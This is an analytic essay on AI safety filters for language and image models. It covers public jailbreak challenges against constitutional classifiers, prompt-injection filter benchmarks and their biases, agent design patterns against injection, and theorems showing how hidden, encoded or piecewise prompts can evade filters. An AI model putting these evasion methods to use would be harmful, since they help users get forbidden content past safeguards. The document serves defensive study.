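In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system that used the technique answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the research, reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four people got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

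Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. This difficulty doesn't protect image services, because anyone who asks for a forbidden picture can see at once whether the attempt worked. The company also left weaknesses unrepaired during the week, but a real service could repair them and investigate users who repeatedly set off its filters.

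Willison objected to making a universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is even stronger for image services, because a single forged photograph can do harm on its own, whereas someone building a weapon needs many correct answers. In the test of the prototype, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, but an image filter with a similar record would have let through dozens of forbidden pictures.

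### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some attacks exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. The output classifier examined an answer without the request, so it could miss content that only made sense alongside the request. They replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. Cheng and colleagues' tests of image products suggest that the same change would help an output check, because their AI judges rated far more pictures safe when they could not see the prompts.

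The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the team put a cheap check in front of it, much as OpenAI does for biology, and sent on only the suspicious exchanges. If *c* is the cost of the cheap check as a fraction of the expensive one's, and *e* is the share of exchanges sent on, then

relative cost = *c* + *e*

In the first version, *c* was about a third and *e* about 10%, so the pair used 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The final version's first check is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, so the pair's relative compute falls to about 5.5%, an eighth of the earlier figure. Like the probe, the detector that Li and colleagues built into image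 generators reuses the model's internal activity.

For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The cost column gives the added computation as a percentage of the older design's.

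| System | Added cost | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's added computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original.

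The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The final version had one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would arise by chance about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, a result that would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. But the questions and payments changed between the tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

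Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original paper. Compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% rate is much lower than the 0.4% of realistic requests that OpenAI's image filters wrongly refused in 2025. However, Anthropic's classifiers screen only for help with weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about, while an image service also has to filter nudity, violence and pictures of real people.

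No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the reward programme had found some for the two-stage version, but only with considerable effort and automated tools. By May, however, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers evades them almost completely.

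Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which gives some protection even when a filter fails. Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, measured this effect for 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. They advise developers not to rely on this protection for the most advanced models.

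### How learned filters came to react to single words

A prompt-injection filter looks for instructions to the model, often in material such as an email or a web page. Attack examples often contain words like "ignore", so a classifier trained on them may learn to treat such words alone as signs of an attack. It can then block a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, much as a word list would.

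Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure this fault. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, with the most frequent word first. For each word *w* they calculated

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*w*) − *R*<sub>attack</sub>(*w*)

where *R* is the word's rank. A word that ranked 3,000th in ordinary requests and 100th in attacks would have a difference of 2,900, which would make it a likely trigger word. After a language model and three human reviewers had removed unsuitable words, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts. Each contains one, two or three of the 113 remaining words.

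The table gives results for some of the filters. The second column comes from harmless prompts that the team did not fill with trigger words.

| Filter | NotInject prompts allowed | Other harmless prompts allowed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
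| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard and Deepset caught most attacks largely because they flagged most prompts, while LlamaGuard3 flagged few and missed most attacks. Li and Liu describe ProtectAI's 56.6% on NotInject as close to random guessing, but a filter that allowed everything would score 100%, because every NotInject prompt is harmless. A good NotInject score is therefore of little use unless the filter also scores well on attacks.

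Some of the bias came from attempts to catch more attacks. Li and Liu added 435 injection examples in formats such as emails and tables, which made up only about 0.6% of the training data. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject prompts that the filter allowed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

To correct the bias, the researchers fed every token in the model's vocabulary into the filter by itself. A single word can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch. The filter then allowed 87.3% of NotInject prompts, up from 64.3%, and recall rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. When they instead trained the existing filter further on the new prompts, it allowed only 68.1% of NotInject prompts.

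The test probably overstates how well this correction works, because the same language model wrote the 1,000 training prompts and the NotInject prompts, using the same instructions. The filter may have learned both to pay less attention to trigger words and to recognise that style of harmless prompt.

Later work supports this suspicion. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three injection filters and added harmless prompts resembling attacks to the training data of two of them. This nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts they had constructed, but many remained on security-related prompts from public collections. One filter had an F1 score above 0.98 on conventional test data but flagged about a third of those public prompts.

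Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold with an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. None of their three filters had one, and the lowest false-positive rates were 23%, 24% and 28%. The filter with the 24% rate adds up weights for the words in a prompt, so it is close to a word list with graded entries. On this measure it did about as well as the other two filters, which are neural networks.

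General safety filters do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), they wrongly refused between 0% and 10.6% of the prompts with three trigger words, depending on the filter. But these filters look for harmful content in general, and the results do not include how many injections they caught.

Models trained to resist injection without a separate filter have the same fault. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such training methods on 61 harmless texts. One model refused about 70% of the texts with trigger words, including instructions for ignoring spaces when comparing two files. The other refused at most 7% of ordinary texts with these words, but 45% to 65% of those about security.

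### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A filter can do well on a test because the test resembles its training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 injection filters on three tests. BIPIA is a collection of emails, tables and programming questions with hidden instructions. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the records and messages that software tools return to an AI agent. Liu set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each test. One of the filters, PIGuard, gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input.

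| Filter | Recall on BIPIA | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best filter on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. Li and Liu also used BIPIA attacks in their test, so InjecGuard's 77.4% recall may be inflated.

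Liu measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of filters:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ was 0.01, so the two tests ranked only about half the pairs of filters in the same order, as expected by chance. Between the two agent tests, τ was 0.28, which corresponds to agreement on about 64% of pairs. The ranking by false positives was more stable, with a τ of 0.67 and agreement on about 83% of pairs. An operator can therefore learn something about a filter's false positives from a similar application, but should test the filter's recall on their own material.

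A filter's false-positive rate on ordinary text did not reliably predict its rate in an agent. At its normal threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of ordinary text, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a message confirming a new password. Because one flagged output stops the task, PIGuard would have blocked about 60% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. An image assistant that reads several web pages before drawing would have the same problem.

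Filters can also learn to recognise which collection a prompt comes from. If one collection contains only attacks and another only ordinary questions, a filter can tell them apart by style alone. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore tests a filter on a collection that was not in its training data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which conventional tests gave AUCs several points higher than this stricter method.

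Publicly available prompts cause a similar problem, because developers may have trained their filters on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Another filter lost only 6.5 points, so a drop this large is not inevitable. High scores on public collections remain common. In July 2026, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reported a recall of 96% on public jailbreak prompts for a filter trained on a different collection.

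All of these tests use attacks that stay the same whatever the filter does. A fixed test measures an average over kinds of attack:

average recall = *p*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*k*</sub>*R*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *p* is each kind's share of the test and *R* is the filter's recall on it. Suppose a test has ten equally common kinds of attack, and a filter catches 99% of nine of them and 10% of the tenth. Its average recall is 90.1%. An adaptive tester who discovers the tenth kind will use nothing else, and against that tester the recall is 10%.

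Persistence helps an attacker even without such a discovery. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the rate in Anthropic's automated test, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would be

1 − 0.956<sup>16</sup> ≈ 51%

Real attempts are not independent, but a person who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than independent attempts would. Liu used only fixed attacks and therefore treats the measured recall of all 15 filters as an upper limit.

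### Restricting what a model can do

Other security specialists doubt that better filters can solve prompt injection. David C makes this argument for Britain's NCSC in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, a database query language, into an ordinary form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database always treats the text as data. A language model has no equivalent separation because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

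David C thinks programmers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. In one example of prompt injection, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's model approves it. A list of known bad phrases offers little protection because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Other researchers have tried to turn this argument into a mathematical proof. David C also warns buyers about products that promise to stop injection altogether.

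The NCSC post recommends assuming that an attacker can mislead the model, and using ordinary software to limit the damage. A model that reads a stranger's email, for instance, should have no more access to the system than the stranger has. The post also recommends logging failed actions, since attackers usually need several attempts.

The post points to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, in which Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) had worked out such restrictions six months earlier. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted material, nothing in that material should be able to trigger a harmful action. They consider filters useful for hindering attacks but unable to guarantee protection. Their six designs give up some of an agent's freedom in exchange for firmer limits.

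In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never reads their results. An image editor of this kind might offer to brighten a photograph, crop it or remove its background. Hidden text in the photograph could not make the editor do anything else, but the editor also could not carry out harmless requests outside the menu, a drawback similar to that of a category ban.

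In a looser design, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a 1930s tram, draw it at night and email the picture to a colleague. A malicious web page could not add another recipient, because the list already names the colleague, but it could still change what the assistant draws. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in a calendar example, where an injection can alter the text of an email but not its recipient. The design also doesn't protect against a malicious user, because the user writes the original request.

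Another design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted material and has no tools. The second has tools but receives only a label in place of the material. Ordinary software later replaces the label with the material itself.

These designs are better suited to stopping unauthorised actions than to deciding which pictures a service should allow. An LLM policy check has to read the user's request and any upload, and its verdict determines whether the generator runs. An operator can deny the model all tools and accept only "pass" or "refuse" as an answer. Hidden text could then only change one answer to the other, but that is enough for a user to evade the filter.

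## Mathematical limits of filtering by prompt

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that filters must fail, no matter how good their training data or written rules are. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no procedure can judge every text by its meaning. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much faster than the model it guards can be unable to recognise some harmful prompts. Both groups wrote about language models, and an image service meets only some of their assumptions.

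### Why no procedure can check every prompt

Glukhov and colleagues' first result concerns prompts that contain a program, such as computer code for the model to follow. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), under which no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program's behaviour has that property or none does.

The reasoning is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would draw a forbidden picture. Take a program that draws nothing, and add a final line that draws the forbidden picture once the rest has finished. The new program draws the picture only if the original one finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

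The theorem assumes programs of any length and a computer with unlimited memory. Real services limit both, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. An image service can also run the request and check the resulting picture. The theorem still allows a filter that makes only one kind of error. For example, a service that refused every prompt containing a program would never let a forbidden one through, but it would also refuse a teacher's short script that draws a bar chart.

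Their second result holds even when texts have a maximum length. It has three assumptions:

- The model can disguise its answer by any reversible rule the user chooses.
- The user may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't.
- A disguised version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden.

Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must never let a forbidden answer through has to block everything. In *Position*, the version published at a conference, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out that this proof covers outputs, not prompts. The first assumption is also hard to meet, because a user who doesn't already know the forbidden answer can't pick a rule that turns it into a particular innocent sentence. The disguised answer would probably look scrambled, and a filter could refuse scrambled text.

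### Permitted pieces and a forbidden whole

Even if a filter judges each request correctly, a user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. The main examples in *LLM Censorship* are malicious programs made of functions that each have ordinary uses. Glukhov and colleagues found a similar idea in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person.

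The filter examines one piece at a time, and other people want the same piece for harmless projects, so it can block the whole only by refusing a piece to everyone. This argument assumes that the user knows how to put the pieces together, so requesting pieces separately is often useless for obtaining forbidden text. For example, a service that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help anyone write a forbidden document, because the user would already have to know its contents.

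The assumption is easier to meet with pictures, because most people can see how a figure and a background fit together, and ordinary editing software can combine them. Sometimes one picture is enough, as when somebody posts a realistic picture of a flooded street as news. The picture may be harmless until then, and no filter inside the image service can check the caption.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a service allows only two different outputs, and a user could still in principle extract any forbidden text as a long series of yes-or-no answers. Extracting an uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, would take about 25 million requests, so this method poses little threat to an image service.

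A filter could check a user's earlier requests as well as the current one. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) recommends judging how much a model's answers help someone infer forbidden information, and concludes that proper defences will inevitably make the model less useful to harmless users. ChatGPT's refusal to draw a coffee cup after a request to remove a watermark may be an example of this.

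### Filters with less computing time than the model

Ball and colleagues start from the fact that operators want filters to run quickly and use little computing power. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of locking a message so that the puzzle is quick to make but takes a fixed number of steps to open. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up. A suitably prepared puzzle looks like random noise to anyone who stops early.

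People phrase innocent requests in so many ways that, in theory, a prompt can carry such a puzzle and still read like an ordinary request. A model with enough time opens the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. The filter runs out of time first, and without the solution it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. If *F* is the filter's false-positive rate, its recall *R* on the hidden prompts satisfies

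*R* ≤ *F* + δ

where δ is a small number that shrinks as the puzzle becomes more secure. To catch 90% of the hidden prompts, the filter would have to refuse about 90% of the innocent prompts they imitate. On an ROC plot, it can do no better than the diagonal.

| Assumption | Does an image service meet it? |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Cryptographers think so but have not proved it |
| The filter is far faster than the model | Often, if the filter is a word list or small classifier |
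| The filter can't see inside the model | Only if the operator chooses such a filter |
| Innocent prompts vary widely, and the filter must accept them | Yes, if users can type whatever they like |
| The model opens the puzzle and obeys the message | Unlikely for a generator alone, conceivable with a reasoning model in front |

"Far faster" here means that if the model can take *t* steps in sequence, the filter is limited to fewer than about *t*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. For a model that takes a trillion steps, the limit would be a million steps if ε were 0.5 and about 63 billion if it were 0.9. The theorem doesn't give a value for ε, so an operator can't use it to calculate how large a filter needs to be.

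Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later conference version, that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Gluch, that the proof leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the model would work. An operator with such a filter might also not need the original model.

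The last assumption in the table is the most controversial. Ball and colleagues prove that one can build a model that solves these puzzles. In 2025 they admitted that the model's behaviour might seem contrived, but replied that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, someone used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but according to Marinov and Fitzgerald, the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to this attack.

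The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is too strong. Ball and colleagues ruled out only an external filter that takes little compute and is guaranteed to work with every possible model. Such a filter would be useful to a regulator who can't inspect a company's model. A company that runs its own image generator needs a filter for only that generator, and it can inspect the generator's internals. The theorem doesn't cover the detector that Li's team built into image generators, because it reads the generator's internal activity.

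Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain language and 66% to 88% after encoding, depending on the code. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain language and 78% to 92% after encoding. Small filters evidently have trouble with encoded text. But encoded text looks odd, so a filter could reject it without decoding it. The hidden prompts in the theorem look ordinary, and the experiment doesn't test that part of the argument.

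### Whether an image generator can do the decoding

Many image generators are diffusion models, which make images by repeatedly removing noise. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) proves that these repeated steps add very little ability to do long sequential calculations, such as those needed to open a time-lock puzzle. If the network inside the model has a fixed number of layers, even unlimited steps let the model solve only problems that some network of fixed depth could solve without them. Time-lock puzzles are not among those problems, if cryptographers are right about them.

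The theorem doesn't cover badly trained networks, or outputs that become more complex as the problem grows, which might include large and detailed pictures. It also concerns problems of unlimited size, so a generator might still solve small ones. But training on pictures and captions probably does little to teach a generator long arithmetic, so it is unlikely to solve a puzzle designed to resist a fast filter.

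A language model that writes out its intermediate steps can do long sequential calculations, and it can do more with a tool that runs code. A system that puts such a model in front of the image generator, such as OpenAI's thinking mode for ChatGPT Images 2.0, might decode a prompt that neither its first filter nor its generator could.

The reasoning model then has to pass instructions to the generator. If they are in words, they must be plain enough for the generator to follow, and a filter placed between the two can check them as well. The safety model that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT Images 2.5 appears to be such a filter. A service that filters only the user's original message can't make this second check. Neither can one in which a single model turns the request directly into a picture, because there may be no written prompt in between.

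The reasoning model can itself also refuse the request after decoding it. It has no disadvantage in computing power, because the same model decodes the request and judges it.

### What an output check adds

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer. It shows that even a filter slower than the model can fail if recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. They add that the problem disappears when harm is easy to recognise in the output. Nudity and gore are usually easy to recognise, so the theorem barely limits output checks for them.

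Other harms depend on facts outside the picture, such as consent. More computing power wouldn't supply those facts, so the theorem doesn't explain why output checks struggle with these harms.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) explains that a picture can also contain a message that no inspection of the picture will reveal, such as a credit card number secretly encoded in a picture of a horse. This matters if someone wants to smuggle data out of a system, but much less for a policy about what pictures show, because the viewer still sees only a horse.

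*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that no prompt can produce a forbidden image if a service has a completely reliable output check and replaces any image that fails it with a safe one. Real checks, including OpenAI's, are not completely reliable.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems establish that some harmful prompts must get through, but not how common they are. Let *p* be the share of violating requests that use an undetectable disguise. If a filter has recall *R* on the others and a false-positive rate *F*, then

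overall recall ≈ (1 − *p*)*R* + *pF*

With *R* at 90% and *F* at 1%, overall recall is 89.9% if one violating request in a thousand uses the disguise, and 45.5% if half of them do. Both results are consistent with the proofs. Ordinary users are very unlikely to write such a prompt by accident, so the theorems also don't limit how well a filter can do on their requests.

The proofs don't establish how much effort an attack takes. Ball's hidden prompts are quick to make, but they only work on a model that will decode them. People who want forbidden pictures have much simpler methods, such as indirect description. This may work because a small filter has learned less than the generator, for instance about which person a description fits.

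It is also much easier to show that a filter fails than to show that it never will, because one forbidden picture is enough to prove failure. Proving that no prompt gets past the filter requires ruling out every possible prompt, and there are about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* proves that even choosing a safe defence from a short list is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A particular filter may still be simple enough to analyse.

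### Word lists and the ways out

These results apply to word lists as well as classifiers, so they give no reason to prefer either. Ball's first theorem covers a word list because the list is much faster than the generator, and according to the 2026 paper, no filter based on the form of a text works in the worst case. A list can decide perfectly whether a prompt contains the word "arrest", but not whether the prompt will lead to a picture of an arrest. Permitted pieces can also combine into a forbidden whole even if none of them contains a listed word.

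One way to escape the limits is to remove the generator's ability to make the forbidden picture. Making such pictures rarer is not enough, according to Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They describe much safety training as a change of weights:

new probability ∝ *w* × old probability

If *w* is small but above zero, every output that was possible before remains possible. A service that makes 4 billion pictures a week would still produce about 4,000 forbidden ones if the chance per picture were one in a million. Wolf et al. (2024) similarly conclude in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out.

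A prompt filter cannot let a prohibited image through if the generator has zero probability of producing one for any prompt. This is hard to achieve because generators combine what they have learned. One that can draw a particular politician and can draw an arrest can probably draw the politician's arrest, even if its training data contained no such picture. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove the generator's ability to draw either the politician or arrests, and would lose the harmless pictures that need that ability. Users can also supply a missing likeness by uploading a photograph, so a service that allows edits would have to restrict them too.

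The other way to avoid these limits is to refuse a whole class of requests that software can recognise with certainty. Turning off uploads works because a request either has a file attached or doesn't, but a ban on photographs of children does not qualify because it relies on a learned detector.

Glukhov and colleagues propose a stricter version in which users choose from approved templates. Suppose an image service offered 20 subjects, 10 styles and 5 backgrounds, and always drew the same picture for the same choices. Staff could inspect all 1,000 pictures in advance, and users could not generate any others. The service would refuse every other request, even harmless ones. Checking what users could assemble from the approved pictures would still take a lot of work, because 1,000 pictures make about 166 million sets of three.

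Kalai and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to recognise a forbidden output. Their method compares several models and releases an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. After at most *T* attempts, it gives up. If *s* of the models are safe, then

risk ≤ *T* × average risk of the *s* safest models

chance of no answer = (1 − *Z*)<sup>*T*</sup>

where *Z* measures how far the models agree. If the safe models each have a one-in-a-million risk and *T* is 100, the combined risk is at most one in 10,000. But if *Z* is 1%, the method returns nothing for about 37% of requests. It also offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on most of the models, because the models then agree on the forbidden output.
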